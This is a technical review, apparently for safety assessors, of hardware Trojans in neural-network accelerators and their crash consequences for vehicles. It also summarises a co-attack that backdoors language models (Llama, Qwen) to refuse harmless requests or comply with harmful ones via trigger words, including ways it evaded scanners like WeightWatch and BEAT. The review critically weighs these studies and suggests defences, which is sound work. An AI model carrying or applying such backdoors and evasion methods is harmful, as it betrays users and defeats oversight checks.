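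The controller handles the camera picture, the weights and the intermediate results, with no labels to tell them apart. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, the picture makes up only 1.23 per cent of the traffic. The Trojan locates it from the pattern of reads and writes. Many classifiers end with a layer that reads many weights and writes very few results. When the ratio of reads to writes suddenly falls, this layer has finished, so the next data should be a new picture. The method would need another cue for networks with a different kind of final layer, such as many object detectors.

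The trigger is a picture of a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Each memory request contains a small piece of the picture, and the Trojan counts how many pieces resemble one another. This takes far less circuitry than recognising an object and tolerates changes to the picture. The trigger still worked about 89 per cent of the time after heavy cropping, according to an extended version of the work, *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020).

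Once active, the 2019 Trojan sets some intermediate results to zero. In the later tests, zeroing 30 per cent of them in the convolutional layers, which extract features from the picture, cut one network's accuracy by 95 per cent. The attacker can ruin the classification this way but cannot choose which wrong answer the network gives.

The 2020 version removes this restriction. It overwrites part of the camera picture with a small pattern that pushes classifiers towards a chosen label, and blanks the area around the pattern to give it more influence. The attacker develops the pattern on public networks. The pattern produced the chosen label more than 80 per cent of the time on the four networks used to develop it, and more than 60 per cent of the time on four others. Without the blanking, the success rate stayed below 2 per cent.

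A targeted attack is therefore possible without the victim's weights, but these results probably overstate its effectiveness. The four other networks were larger or smaller versions of the first four and sorted pictures into the same 1,000 classes. A car maker's own network, with different classes and private training data, would be a harder target.

False triggers are another weakness. With one reference pattern, the Trojan reacted to 0.02 per cent of 1.28 million ordinary photographs. (The text of the 2019 paper gives 0.2 per cent, but its table agrees with the lower figure.) At that rate, a camera taking 30 pictures a second, or 108,000 an hour, would cause more than 20 false triggers an hour. With two reference patterns there were no false triggers, but 1.28 million pictures amount to only 12 hours of driving, which a fleet covers in minutes.

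The untargeted Trojan occupied 0.088 per cent of the memory controller's area, according to chip-design software. The researchers simulated its effects on networks but did not manufacture it. A car maker could counter it by having the accelerator encrypt and authenticate data before they reach the controller, which should prevent the controller from reading the picture or altering it unnoticed. Zhao and colleagues consider a stronger measure that also hides the pattern of memory accesses, but judge the extra memory traffic impractical for accelerators.

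### A design tool that adds a counter

An attacker can avoid the timing problem by tampering after the network exists. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) placed the tampering in FINN, an open-source tool that turns a trained network into circuits for an FPGA. A FINN accelerator has separate circuits for each layer, whereas the DPU runs one layer after another on the same circuits.

The attacker alters FINN in advance and never sees the customer's network or data. The attacker could be a dishonest developer or someone who has compromised any part of the software environment in which FINN runs. When the customer converts a network, the altered tool adds a Trojan to the final layer, which outputs the class scores, and leaves the network and its weights unchanged.

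The Trojan counts the images that the accelerator has processed. When the count reaches a preset number, the Trojan raises or lowers the score of one class, or swaps the scores of two classes, either periodically or continuously from then on. The researchers set the number to five and tested a small network for handwritten digits and a larger one for images of ten kinds of object, both on a real FPGA board.

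| Change to the scores | When it happens | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untampered) | – | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| One class raised | Every fifth picture | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| One class raised | From the fifth picture on | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Two classes swapped | Every fifth picture | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Two classes swapped | From the fifth picture on | 74.74% | 68.97% |
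| One class lowered | Every fifth picture | 91.43% | 83.29% |
| One class lowered | From the fifth picture on | 84.33% | 78.84% |

An accuracy of 10 per cent is what an accelerator achieves by giving the same answer to everything when there are ten classes.

FINN's own checks missed the Trojan. *Functional Verification*, a page of FINN's documentation, explains that users can simulate the network at several stages of the conversion to confirm that its behaviour has not changed. According to Ahmed and colleagues, each check supports only one input and resets the circuit first. The counter therefore starts from zero every time and never reaches five, however many pictures are checked.

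Processing five images in a row without a reset would trigger the tested Trojan. Any ordinary accuracy test on the finished board would expose the severe versions, and even the mildest would show up in the results for the class whose score it lowers. The experiment reveals a gap in FINN's checks, but normal acceptance testing would catch the Trojan.

Ahmed and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose a higher count, but this helps the attacker only up to a point. At 30 pictures a second, a count of one million takes more than nine hours. If the counter restarts whenever the driver switches off the car, a commuter's car would never reach that count, though a robotaxi might. A tester who runs the accelerator without interruption for longer than the vehicle's longest shift, and checks the outputs throughout, would therefore catch a counter that can do harm during a shift.

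The attacker also has little control over the outcome. The counter triggers the Trojan regardless of where the car is, and if the Trojan constantly raised the score for one class, the manufacturer could hardly miss the resulting errors. The researchers plan to study triggers that depend on the input, which would make the attack more selective.

The Trojan increased the numbers of the two main types of logic element by up to 6.71 and 7.49 per cent in the digit network, and by up to 2.50 and 3.98 per cent in the larger one. The accelerator processed at most 3.5 per cent fewer pictures per second, and its power consumption changed by about half a per cent. A customer who has only the tampered version has no baseline to compare these figures with. But FINN is open source, so the customer can convert the same network with a clean copy of the tool and compare the results. The differences should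 be easy to find, because the Trojan appears in the generated C++ code before another tool turns that code into circuits.

### Access, knowledge and precision compared

| Trojan | Access the attacker needs | Knowledge of the network | Effect | Added circuitry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable Trojan (Warnecke and colleagues) | The chip design or factory, then the car | All weights, but only after the car is on sale | One kind of sign becomes another when the marker is present | 0.24% of the accelerator |
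| Memory Trojan (Zhao and colleagues) | The memory controller's design | None | Classification fails when the fractal appears | 0.088% of the memory controller |
| Extended memory Trojan (Hu and colleagues) | The memory controller's design | None, but similar public networks help | A chosen label when the fractal appears | 0.24% of the memory controller |
| Weight-leaking Trojan (Wu and colleagues) | The chip design or factory, then a device to measure | The structure only | Reveals weights without causing a misreading | Designed to stay below 0.5% |
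| Counter Trojan (Ahmed and colleagues) | The tool that generates the circuits | None | Chosen classes go wrong after a set number of pictures | 2.5–7.5% more of the main logic elements |

Each percentage in the last column is a share of a different whole, so the column cannot be used to rank the Trojans by how easy they are to find. The memory controller, for example, is a small part of an accelerator. Hu and colleagues estimate that the untargeted memory Trojan would make up about 0.00024 per cent of a large accelerator similar to Google's TPU.

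Unlike the attacker Amgain and colleagues assume, none of these attackers starts with full access to both the chip and the network. They instead need a second visit or a conspicuous trigger, or they achieve a cruder effect. Warnecke and colleagues achieved the most selective misreading, but their attack is the only one in the table that requires someone to prepare each target car. Comparing the altered chip's outputs with those of a second, independent chip could reveal the false weights.

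If the car maker generates its own FPGA circuits for the accelerator, an assessor should first check the tools and the configuration file, because an attacker can reach both without access to a chip factory. If the car maker buys finished chips, the supplier's tools are harder to check, so the assessor should find out who designed the memory controller and ask about test interfaces as well as the usual routes for writing to the accelerator.

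## Accelerators altered together with the model

A car maker that has trained a sign-recognition network may send it to a chip company, which converts the network to run on its accelerator. A dishonest chip company then has both the weights and the circuit design, so it can divide the attack between the network and the chip. Unlike the attacker Warnecke and colleagues describe, it does not have to copy the network from a finished car.

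Splitting the attack between the network and the chip makes it easier to hide. A circuit that recognised a small coloured square in a picture would need many multiplications and a lot of space, but the network already performs such multiplications. Changing the answer is easier in the chip, where a small circuit can add a number to one of the final scores. Scanners for neural backdoors look for a link between a marker and a wrong label, which a network would contain if it turned marked stop signs into speed limits by itself. If the network only recognises the marker and the chip only changes the score, neither misreads a sign on its own.

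### Two attacks from 2018

In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) left the weights unchanged but used them to plan the Trojan. Their attacker works in the chip's supply chain and knows every weight, because the designer has built the trained network into the circuits. The attacker chooses one image and calculates the activations it produces, which are the outputs of the neurons in each layer of the network.

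The Trojan sits in one layer and compares the activations from the previous layer with those of the chosen image. If they match, it changes its own layer's activations from H to H + p. The attacker works out how strongly each neuron influences each class and alters the most influential ones first, so that p changes as few neurons as possible.

In a seven-layer classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this method changed the label of a chosen digit by altering an average of 0.03 per cent of the neurons in the fifth layer, or about two out of 5,880. Forcing one particular wrong label required altering 0.39 per cent, or about 23. The paper's abstract gives 0.03 per cent for a particular label, which disagrees with its results table. The network's answers on the test images did not change. Clements and Lao simulated the attack in software and did not build a circuit.

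The attack is poorly suited to a moving car because only one exact image triggers it, and a camera almost never produces the same picture twice. The paper suggests that the circuit could accept close matches, but reports no test of how close they would have to be.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2018) altered both the network and the chip in *Hu-Fu*. Their attacker supplies the accelerator and the software that prepares networks for it. The attacker trains a small part of the network to give wrong answers, freezes that part, and trains the remaining weights until the whole network is accurate. In normal operation the chip uses all the weights. When someone activates the Trojan, the chip sets the contribution of the remaining weights to zero, so only the part trained to give wrong answers determines the output.

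They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the Trojan active, the network mistook aeroplanes for cars and vice versa in 92.6 per cent of cases. Its accuracy was 91.78 per cent when the Trojan was inactive, 0.01 percentage points below the original. A version for chips that add up results in a different order succeeded in 70.4 per cent of cases.

The attack needs no sticker because the trigger is in the hardware, but something has to switch the chip into its malicious mode. In the simplest version this requires physical access to a wire, as Amgain and colleagues object, but Li and colleagues also list triggers based on voltage or a sensor. A more serious weakness of the attack is that the weights contain the complete wrong behaviour, so an inspector who guessed which part of the network to run alone could find it on any computer.

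### How HAMLOCK divides the work

Amgain and colleagues presented the HAMLOCK attack at USENIX Security in August 2026. The victim either downloads a doctored network or trains a clean one and sends it to a chip supplier who doctors it. The supplier knows all the weights and has a few ordinary images, such as those a customer provides for checking the chip's performance.

The supplier first edits a neuron so that it responds strongly to the marker. In the simplest version this neuron is in the first layer and has the activation

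a = σ(w·x + b),

where x is the image, w the neuron's weights, b a constant and σ a function that rises with its input. The supplier makes the neuron insensitive to everything outside the marker's area, then adjusts either the weights or the marker's colours to make the response as large as possible. With a suitable b, the activation stays below a threshold τ for ordinary images and exceeds it for marked ones. The rest of the network still gives marked images their correct labels.

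A small circuit in the chip monitors this neuron. The chip stores numbers in a form of scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent and a string of digits, so the circuit can detect from the sign or the exponent alone that the activation has crossed the threshold. A second circuit then raises the score of the attacker's chosen class above all the others.

A defender who examined every neuron in the first layer might notice the edited one. The researchers therefore designed another version with three edited neurons in three randomly chosen layers. The Trojan activates only if all three neurons exceed their thresholds. The supplier chooses neurons that the network can do without, so editing them reduces accuracy only slightly.

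To state the result formally, let F(x; h) be the label that the edited network gives to image x on hardware h. Let h₀ be an untampered chip and h₁ the altered one. For an image x with correct label y, and the same image x′ with the marker added, the attacker wants

F(x; h₀) = F(x; h₁) = F(x′; h₀) = y, but F(x′; h₁) = yₜ,

where yₜ is the attacker's label. Unlike the attack by Möller and colleagues, which works only for a few images chosen in advance, HAMLOCK is meant to work for any image that carries the marker.

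### Results on traffic signs and other images

The marker was a three-by-three-pixel square. The researchers tested one small network on MNIST and two larger ones, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, on each of the other datasets.

| Images | Largest loss of clean accuracy | Attack success, one neuron | Attack success, three neurons | Attack success on untampered hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.4 points | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
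| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 1.0 points | 100% | 96.8–97.0% | 0.0–0.2% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.8 points | 100% | 93.6–96.0% | 0.5–0.6% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 2.8 points | 100% | 93.0–97.0% | 0.1% |

The three-neuron version of the attack used 100 ordinary images for calibration. With only five images, it still succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, so withholding data from the supplier gives little protection.

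The traffic-sign images were 32 pixels wide, so if an 80-centimetre stop sign filled the picture, three pixels would correspond to a 7.5-centimetre sticker. The programmable Trojan that Warnecke and colleagues tested needed a 20-centimetre square. But Amgain and colleagues added their markers digitally, always at the same size, whereas a real sticker covers more pixels as the car approaches. They also report no test of a printed marker, which might work less well, as it did for Oyama and colleagues.

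The success rates probably also come from simulating the Trojan's effect, since the paper reports no experiments on a manufactured chip or an FPGA board.

The researchers also tested a circuit that required two markers, one in each bottom corner. Either marker alone had no effect, but the attack succeeded every time both were present. The paper proposes other conditions, such as a particular sign in fog, markers in a set order or a certain mileage, but gives no results for them.

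### Why separate inspections miss the attack

If the car maker asks one laboratory to examine the network and another to examine the chip, both could do their work well and still approve a system that misreads marked stop signs. The first laboratory runs the network on its own computers and finds no pattern that produces a wrong label, because the network labels even marked images correctly. The second finds a few comparators and an adder among the many that an accelerator contains. Nothing in the circuit shows which pictures will activate it, because that information is in the weights.

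The experiments support the first half of this argument. Amgain and colleagues tried two scanners for backdoored networks. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that pushes images of every class towards one label, and MNTD is a separate network trained to recognise backdoored ones. Neither flagged HAMLOCK, but both also missed DFBA, an ordinary neural backdoor included for comparison, so this result alone is little evidence of a benefit from involving the chip.

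Two other defences, IBD-PSC and TED, give better evidence. They try to recognise marked images as the network processes them. They caught between 81 and 100 per cent of DFBA's marked images, but could not distinguish HAMLOCK's from ordinary images. The researchers ran these tests without the altered chip, as a laboratory that had only the network would. They also tested STRIP and BBCAL, which need only the system's inputs and outputs, both with and without the Trojan. These two methods did little better than chance even when the Trojan was changing the labels. They also missed most of DFBA's marked images, so they may simply be weak methods.

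Further training does not help much either. It removed nearly all the backdoors that Möller and colleagues created, but after several kinds of retraining and pruning, HAMLOCK's single-neuron attack still succeeded every time and its three-neuron attack at least 89.5 per cent of the time. Retraining works by correcting mistakes, and the edited network makes none on marked images. If the defender trains on correctly labelled marked images, this may reinforce the neuron's response.

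Pruning removes neurons that stay silent on ordinary images, and the researchers adjusted the single-neuron version of HAMLOCK so that its neuron would not stay silent. The abstract's claim that HAMLOCK avoids these defences without adapting to them is therefore not quite right for pruning.

An assessor who has both the network and the chip can run checks that someone with only one of them could not. The network's structure shows which values should influence the final scores, so comparing the two designs could reveal a wire that has no counterpart in the network, such as one running directly from an early neuron to the "speed limit" score. The assessor should also be able to search the network for small patterns that activate a neuron unusually strongly, then test the finished accelerator with them. Amgain and colleagues concede that the marker is easy to reconstruct from the edited network,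 but they did not try this combined test. The three-neuron version would probably make the search much longer.

### Why language models need a different payload

Raising one score is enough to fool a classifier, because it gives a single answer. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates new scores for each one. If a circuit kept raising the score for "No", the model would write "No No No". In a coherent reply, the right token changes from step to step, depending on the question and the text so far.

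In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026) looked for a payload that could produce such replies. They first tried adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations in one layer, which can steer a model towards a type of answer. Llama-2-7B refused up to 82 per cent of triggered requests when the list had 2,048 numbers, but at most 27 per cent when it had 100. The chip would therefore have had to store a long list, which would make the Trojan larger and easier to find.

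They solved this by putting the reply in the weights as well. They edited the model so that a combination of activations that ordinary text should not produce leads to the kind of reply the attacker wants. When the Trojan detects its trigger, it writes this combination into a few activations in two or three layers, at only one token, and the edited model generates the rest of the reply itself. On untampered hardware, nothing supplies the combination, so the model answers normally.

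### Comparisons instead of thresholds

The trigger is also harder to recognise in text than in images, where a marker in the corner affects the same part of the network each time. A trigger word can appear anywhere in a sentence, and the surrounding words change the activations it produces. The researchers first tried HAMLOCK's method of making one activation unusually large. As they widened the gap between triggered and ordinary text, detection of the trigger rose from 79 to 98 per cent. But the share of triggered text caught by WeightWatch, a scanner that looks for traces of edited weights, also rose, from 4.5 to 87.5 per cent.

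They replaced the threshold with comparisons between pairs of activations. If hᵢ is the activation at position i, the circuit checks up to eight conditions of the form

hᵢ > hⱼ

and activates only if all of them hold. A comparison depends on the order of two numbers and not on their size. The condition holds for 3 and 2, and it still holds if the context doubles both or adds ten to both. None of the activations has to be unusually large, which leaves less for a scanner to find.

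The researchers chose pairs whose order already tended to differ between triggered and ordinary text, then edited the weights slightly to make the difference more reliable. In the setting they adopted, the circuit detected 98 to 100 per cent of triggered prompts and wrongly activated on 0.7 to 1.7 per cent of ordinary ones.

### Triggers that the model writes itself

An accelerator first processes the user's prompt and then generates the reply, and its control signals show which stage it is in. The Trojan can use these signals to ignore the prompt and activate only if the model writes the trigger word in its reply. Amgain and colleagues call this a self-generated trigger. In their example, a user asks the model to recommend an AI assistant, the model begins to mention OpenAI, and that word activates the Trojan.

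A filter that checks prompts cannot stop this attack because the prompt contains no trigger. The Trojan activates when the model writes the trigger word, which can happen when an innocent user asks an ordinary question. The attacker therefore does not have to send anything, but cannot control when the Trojan activates.

### Success rates for three models

The researchers tested whether the attack could make the model express dislike of a topic, refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. The table gives the success rate on triggered prompts with the Trojan and, in brackets, the rate for the same edited model without the Trojan.

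| Model | Expressing dislike | Refusing harmless requests | Complying with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion weights) | 93.7% (3.4%) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-3B (3.1 billion) | 96.7% (0.5%) | 99.9% (3.3%) | 82.4% (3.1%) |
| Llama-2-7B (6.7 billion) | 90.1% (1.2%) | 99.7% (9.4%) | 82.0% (0.0%) |

With self-generated triggers, the refusal attack succeeded in 99.7 per cent of cases on Qwen and 99.9 per cent on Llama. In a separate test on Llama, with the word "OpenAI" as the trigger, the attack succeeded in only 76 per cent of cases. It did not activate on closely related names, whereas an attack contained entirely in the model's weights activated on 70 per cent of them.

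The Trojan was more noticeable than the success rates suggest. It raised Qwen's refusal rate from 1.7 to 5.1 per cent on ordinary prompts without a trigger, and from 10.4 to 17.4 per cent in the test of self-generated triggers. A customer who had measured the model's refusal rate on another computer would have a good chance of noticing the increase.

None of these models processes camera images or controls a vehicle. The results matter for perception systems mainly because they show that an attack split between the model and the chip can affect more than the choice of a label. They do not show that an attacker could make a driving model plan a convincing but dangerous route.

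### An FPGA test on a much smaller model

The researchers measured the hardware by adding the Trojan to an open-source FPGA design that runs a language model with about 260,000 weights. GPT-2-XL, the smallest model they attacked, is almost 6,000 times larger. They state that their simulation of this circuit confirms that the hardware works, not that the attack produces the intended text. The complete attack, with an edited model of useful size running on an altered chip, has therefore not been demonstrated.

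For the small design, the paper reports four more lookup tables (the FPGA's basic logic elements) on top of 232,998, and six more flip-flops, which each store one bit. It also reports that estimated power rises from 10.294 to 10.301 watts, or 0.07 per cent.

The figure of four lookup tables cannot be the Trojan's full size. Each comparison involves two 32-bit numbers, or 64 bits in all, but a lookup table on this FPGA has only six inputs, so four tables could not hold even one comparison. The design software may have saved logic elsewhere, which would hide part of the Trojan's size. The paper also states that the share of lookup tables in use rose from 25.78 to 25.82 per cent, an increase of roughly 360 on a chip with about 900,000. An addition of that size would still be small, at about 0.15 per cent of the design, but an assessor should not rely on the figure of four.

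### The claim that the Trojan is undetectable

In their abstract, Amgain and colleagues call HAMLOCK's hardware Trojan "undetectable" and say it adds area and power overhead "as low as 0.01%". Their estimates of this overhead depend heavily on the accelerator.

| Accelerator for | Added area, one / three neurons | Added power, one / three neurons |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.08% / 0.10% | 1.14% / 3.39% |
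| ResNet-18 | Below 0.01% / below 0.01% | Below 0.01% / 0.01% |
| LeNet (used for MNIST) | 0.05% / 0.06% | 0.02% / 0.05% |

The Trojan is the same size in every row, but it makes up a larger share of the VGG-16 accelerator because that design is very compact and uses only 0.70 milliwatts, compared with 186.7 milliwatts for the ResNet-18 design. A Trojan is therefore harder to hide in a small, efficient chip, although these are the chips HAMLOCK targets.

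These figures come from design software using a library for 45-nanometre chips, a much older process than the one used for current car computers. The researchers did not make a chip or test any hardware. They argue that normal differences between chips would hide the Trojan from side-channel measurements, and that logic tests would almost never produce the activations that trigger it. Both arguments are plausible for the ResNet-18 design. It is less clear that a 3.39 per cent increase in power would stay hidden, and only measurements could show whether a tester would notice it. Ahmed and colleagues, by contrast, ran their simpler counter Trojan on a real FPGA board.

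The later study, by Amgain and colleagues, also left out physical side-channel tests. They explain why a tool that searches circuit designs for Trojans should miss theirs, but publish no detection rate for that tool. They did simulate the circuit with 50,000 to 100,000 random inputs, none of which activated the payload. This shows that random testing would not quickly expose the Trojan, but a careful inspector would also use other methods.

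One of the researchers' tests, a method called BEAT that needs only the model's replies, did detect the attack. When the harmful reply began immediately, BEAT caught 93 per cent of triggered prompts on Llama and 97 per cent on Qwen, at a setting that wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary prompts. When the researchers delayed the harmful part by 32 tokens, detection fell to between 5 and 12 per cent. These results show that testing the model and chip together can work, although an attacker who knows the test can avoid it. The delay also adapted the attack to a particular defence, although the abstract says the attack needs no such adaptation.

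There is good evidence that scanning only the network will miss this kind of attack. But the Trojan in the chip cannot yet be called undetectable, because nobody has tried to detect it in a physical chip.

### Which vehicles and robots the attack fits

HAMLOCK is easiest to build into a chip designed for one network, where each neuron has a fixed position in the circuit. On a programmable accelerator, the same arithmetic unit calculates one neuron after another, so the watching circuit has to identify when the unit is calculating the edited neuron. Amgain and colleagues argue that the supplier's software could always send the edited neurons to the altered units, but they report no experiment. They exclude general-purpose GPUs from their study.

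The main computers of self-driving cars are mostly programmable. Tesla designs its own chip with processors specialised for neural networks, but these run whichever network Tesla loads. Nvidia's Orin, which several car makers use, combines a GPU with separate accelerators for neural networks. Many robots use the same chip in Nvidia's Jetson modules. A maker that regularly sends new networks to its vehicles needs a programmable chip, because one fixed to a single network would soon be out of date.

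Chips built for a single network are better suited to small, low-power devices with a fixed task, which are HAMLOCK's stated target. The paper mentions autonomous vehicles as a use for specialised accelerators, but names no car or robot that contains a single-network chip. In a vehicle, such a chip could be inside a camera or another sensor that processes its own data, so an assessor should ask about the processors in purchased sensors as well as those in the main computer.

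For a programmable accelerator, what matters most is who converts the network. If the car maker trained it, converts it with tools it trusts and loads the result itself, the supplier cannot edit the neurons, and the watching circuit has no reliable signal to detect. If the supplier has to do the conversion, the car maker can keep the original network, have an independent firm convert it too, and compare the two versions. Conversion tools round numbers differently, so differences would not prove tampering, but a few neurons with heavily altered weights would need an explanation. Neither precaution helps if the car maker downloaded a network that already contained the edits.

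## From a false reading to a crash: working out the consequences for a vehicle

A misread stop sign does no harm if the car's map lists the sign and the planner stops the car anyway. To find out whether a tampered part endangers anyone, an assessor has to follow its false output through the rest of the car and note, at each step, what must be true for the error to reach the next one.

Suppose an altered AI chip labels a stop sign bearing an attacker's mark as a speed limit. The error reaches the planner only if no map or other source contradicts it and the network repeats the false label for enough frames. Even then, the error has no effect if the car is already braking behind a lorry. If the car enters the junction, a collision requires someone to be crossing. These conditions would rarely coincide by chance, but an attacker can choose a busy junction that is missing from the map.

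Zhang and colleagues drew graphs of this kind in their survey of sensor attacks, with errors as nodes and the conditions for passing them on as arrows. Whether an error was passed on usually depended on how precisely the attacker controlled it, how many consecutive frames it lasted and how close to the vehicle it appeared.

### Six payloads and their usual results

| Payload | Usual result | What can change the result |
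|---|---|---|
| Missing object | Fail-dangerous: the planner has no reason to brake | Another sensor reports the object, and fusion accepts it |
| False object | Fail-safe: the car brakes or steers around it | Traffic close behind, or a swerve into another lane |
| Wrong class | Depends on the classes: reading "stop" as "speed limit" is dangerous, the reverse causes a needless stop | A map that lists the sign |
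| Wrong distance | Fail-dangerous if the object seems too far away, fail-safe if it seems too near | A second measurement of distance |
| Delay | Fail-dangerous: the car reacts to where things used to be | Software that notices the late data and stops the car |
| Silence | Fail-safe: the car notices the loss of data and stops | Software that takes missing data for an empty road |

The LiDAR tests by Hallyburton and Pajic fit this pattern. The vehicle stopped when the data ceased, abandoned its mission when false people appeared in the data, and had a collision when a barrel vanished from it. A false reading of zero, however, differs from missing data. In the simulated brake-pedal test, the controller treated a zero as meaning that the driver was not braking.

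Stopping is not always safe either. Suppose a false object makes a car brake at 7 m/s² from 35 mph (15.6 m/s) while another car follows one second behind, a gap of 15.6 metres. The driver behind can brake just as hard but takes 1.5 seconds to react, and covers 23.4 metres in that time. The gap is 7.8 metres too short, so the second car hits the first at about 10 m/s (23 mph). Stopping on a level crossing or just beyond a blind bend can be worse.

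### How long an obstacle has to stay hidden

Now suppose the same car approaches a stationary obstacle that it cannot steer around. Assume a reaction time t of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration a of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. One run of the detection network takes about 0.1 seconds, the normal figure in Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*. The other 0.4 seconds allow for confirming the object over a few frames and building up brake pressure. At speed v, the stopping distance is

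d = vt + v²/2a = 7.8 + 17.4 = 25.2 metres.

If the car would normally detect the obstacle at a distance D, the attacker has to hide it for

T = (D − d)/v

to make a collision unavoidable. For an obstacle normally detected at 60 metres, T is 2.2 seconds. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Conditions | Stopping distance | T if normally detected at 60 m | T if normally detected at 30 m |
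|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s reaction, 7 m/s² | 25.2 m | 2.2 s | 0.3 s |
| 0.5 s reaction, 4 m/s² (wet road) | 38.2 m | 1.4 s | Collision even without an attack |
| 1.5 s reaction (human driver), 7 m/s² | 40.8 m | 1.2 s | Collision even without an attack |

An attack too brief to cause a crash on an open road may be long enough to cause one on a street where obstacles first come into view at 30 metres. A LiDAR that turns ten times a second completes only three turns in 0.3 seconds.

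The impact speed rises quickly once the car has passed the 25.2-metre point. If the obstacle reappears at 20 metres, a third of a second later, the car hits it at 8.5 m/s (19 mph), and if it reappears at 7.8 metres or less, the car hits it at full speed. By the same calculation, a car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop, so the laser spoofing by Sato and colleagues, which worked down to 20 metres, lasted long enough to cause a crash.

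### Delay as a longer reaction time

A delay in perception has the same effect as a driver who reacts more slowly. Chen and colleagues studied Pix2Seq, a detection network that writes out its list of objects one item at a time until it produces an end marker. They computed a slight disturbance of the camera image that keeps the network from reaching this marker. The average processing time per image rose from about 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. A car at 35 mph travels 50 metres in 3.2 seconds, so the stopping distance in the example grows from 25 to almost 74 metres.

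In simulation, the attacked car hit the vehicle ahead in all 40 runs, and it also ran a red light. It had no collisions without the attack. The car's controller could extrapolate other vehicles' movements to cover a short delay, but such controllers commonly look only about two seconds ahead.

The disturbance also corrupted the list of objects, so delay alone may not have caused every collision. The car relied only on cameras, and the disturbance would not slow a network that does a fixed amount of work per image. But a Trojan that stalled the AI accelerator could delay any network, and the distances above would still apply.

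Delaying the data from only one sensor can also make a car miss an object. Zhang and colleagues delayed recorded LiDAR data by one second before combining them with current camera images. The fusion network then missed a vehicle ten metres ahead.

### ShrinkBox: a wrong distance behind a good score

Some inexpensive driver-assistance systems estimate distance from a single camera. A detector draws a box around each car, and a second network judges the distance mainly from the height of the box, since nearer cars look taller. The relation is roughly

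d = k/h + c,

where h is the height of the box and k and c are constants fitted to the data.

In *ShrinkBox*, Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025) trained a neural backdoor into the detector. The backdoor makes the detector draw a smaller box around any car carrying a certain patch. They chose the reduction so that the car would seem five metres further away. With the patch present, the mean distance error rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres. They poisoned half of the suitable training examples to get this result, but poisoning 10 to 20 per cent was enough for an error of about five metres. With 4 per cent poisoned, the attack success rate was already 96 per cent.

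A car travelling at 35 mph covers the added error of 3.84 metres in 0.25 seconds. In the stopping example, a car that starts to brake hard 3.84 metres too late hits the obstacle at 7.3 m/s (16 mph). A system that normally brakes earlier could still stop in time despite the error.

The usual accuracy score for detectors hardly reveals the problem. It counts a detection as correct if the predicted box overlaps the annotated one sufficiently, and the backdoored detector draws normal boxes around cars without the patch. On images with the patch, Shahzad and colleagues compared the predictions with annotations that they had shrunk as well, so the small boxes counted as correct. A customer who received the poisoned test data along with the detector would get the same reassuring score. (With less than 5 per cent of the training examples poisoned, the scores with and without the patch differed more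 noticeably.)

Even correct annotations might not reveal the failure. If c is zero, making a car at 25 metres seem to be at 30 shrinks the height and width of its box by a sixth. The smaller box still covers 69 per cent of the original, so a common version of the score, which requires only 50 per cent overlap, would still count it as correct. A stricter version, averaged over thresholds up to 95 per cent, would fall. Measuring the error in metres would reveal the failure directly, but only on images with the patch, which a tester would not know about.

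The experiment used still photographs with the patch added digitally, and the researchers did not test whether a warning came too late. A radar or LiDAR would measure the distance independently. The attack involved no altered hardware, but the result applies to any tampered part that changes a measurement slightly. An assessor should check how the planner uses a measurement before accepting a score for it.

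### What fusion absorbs and what it passes on

Sensor fusion can tolerate a false reading that another sensor contradicts. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), simple LiDAR spoofing succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against some fusion algorithms. The paper also tested a "frustum attack", which places false points in the same direction as a real object but at a different distance. A single camera image shows direction well but distance poorly, so the two sensors still seem to agree. The attack defeated eight detection algorithms, including some that used both sensors.

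An attacker inside the LiDAR can do this with little information about the vehicle. In *What Would Trojans Do?*, Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assumed a Trojan with access only to one sensor's data packets. Its design uses the packet format but no information about the sensor's height, the car's other sensors or the driving software. It can change the measured distances but not the angles, and it has to keep the number and timing of points plausible. The sensor's height turned out to be easy to estimate from the points on the ground.

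The researchers ran simulated attacks on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, while it was fusing camera and LiDAR data. In one test, a false object caused emergency braking. In another, the Trojan replayed recent LiDAR data in reverse order, and the car crashed into a stopped vehicle. Neither attack required the Trojan to recognise anything in the scene.

Hallyburton and colleagues conclude that an attack on the camera alone has little effect on safety. In their analysis, errors of about 100 pixels in the camera detections barely affected a fusion algorithm, while errors of half a metre in the LiDAR detections degraded it badly. Their result is good evidence about obstacles but not about stop signs and traffic lights, which the car reads with its cameras.

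They also ran the attacks on recorded drives with four designs. The first used only LiDAR, and the second used ordinary fusion. The third added a monitor that rejects objects supported by only one sensor, and the fourth tracked objects in 3D separately for each sensor before combining the tracks. The table gives the share of 36 KITTI scenes in which the attack made the car perceive more danger than before.

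| Attack on the LiDAR data | LiDAR only | Ordinary fusion | Fusion with monitor | Separate tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object | 97% | 56% | 25% | 3% |
| Data replayed in reverse | 36% | 44% | 17% | 14% |
| Object moved nearer or further | 65% | 60% | 35% | 0% |
| Object removed | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0% |

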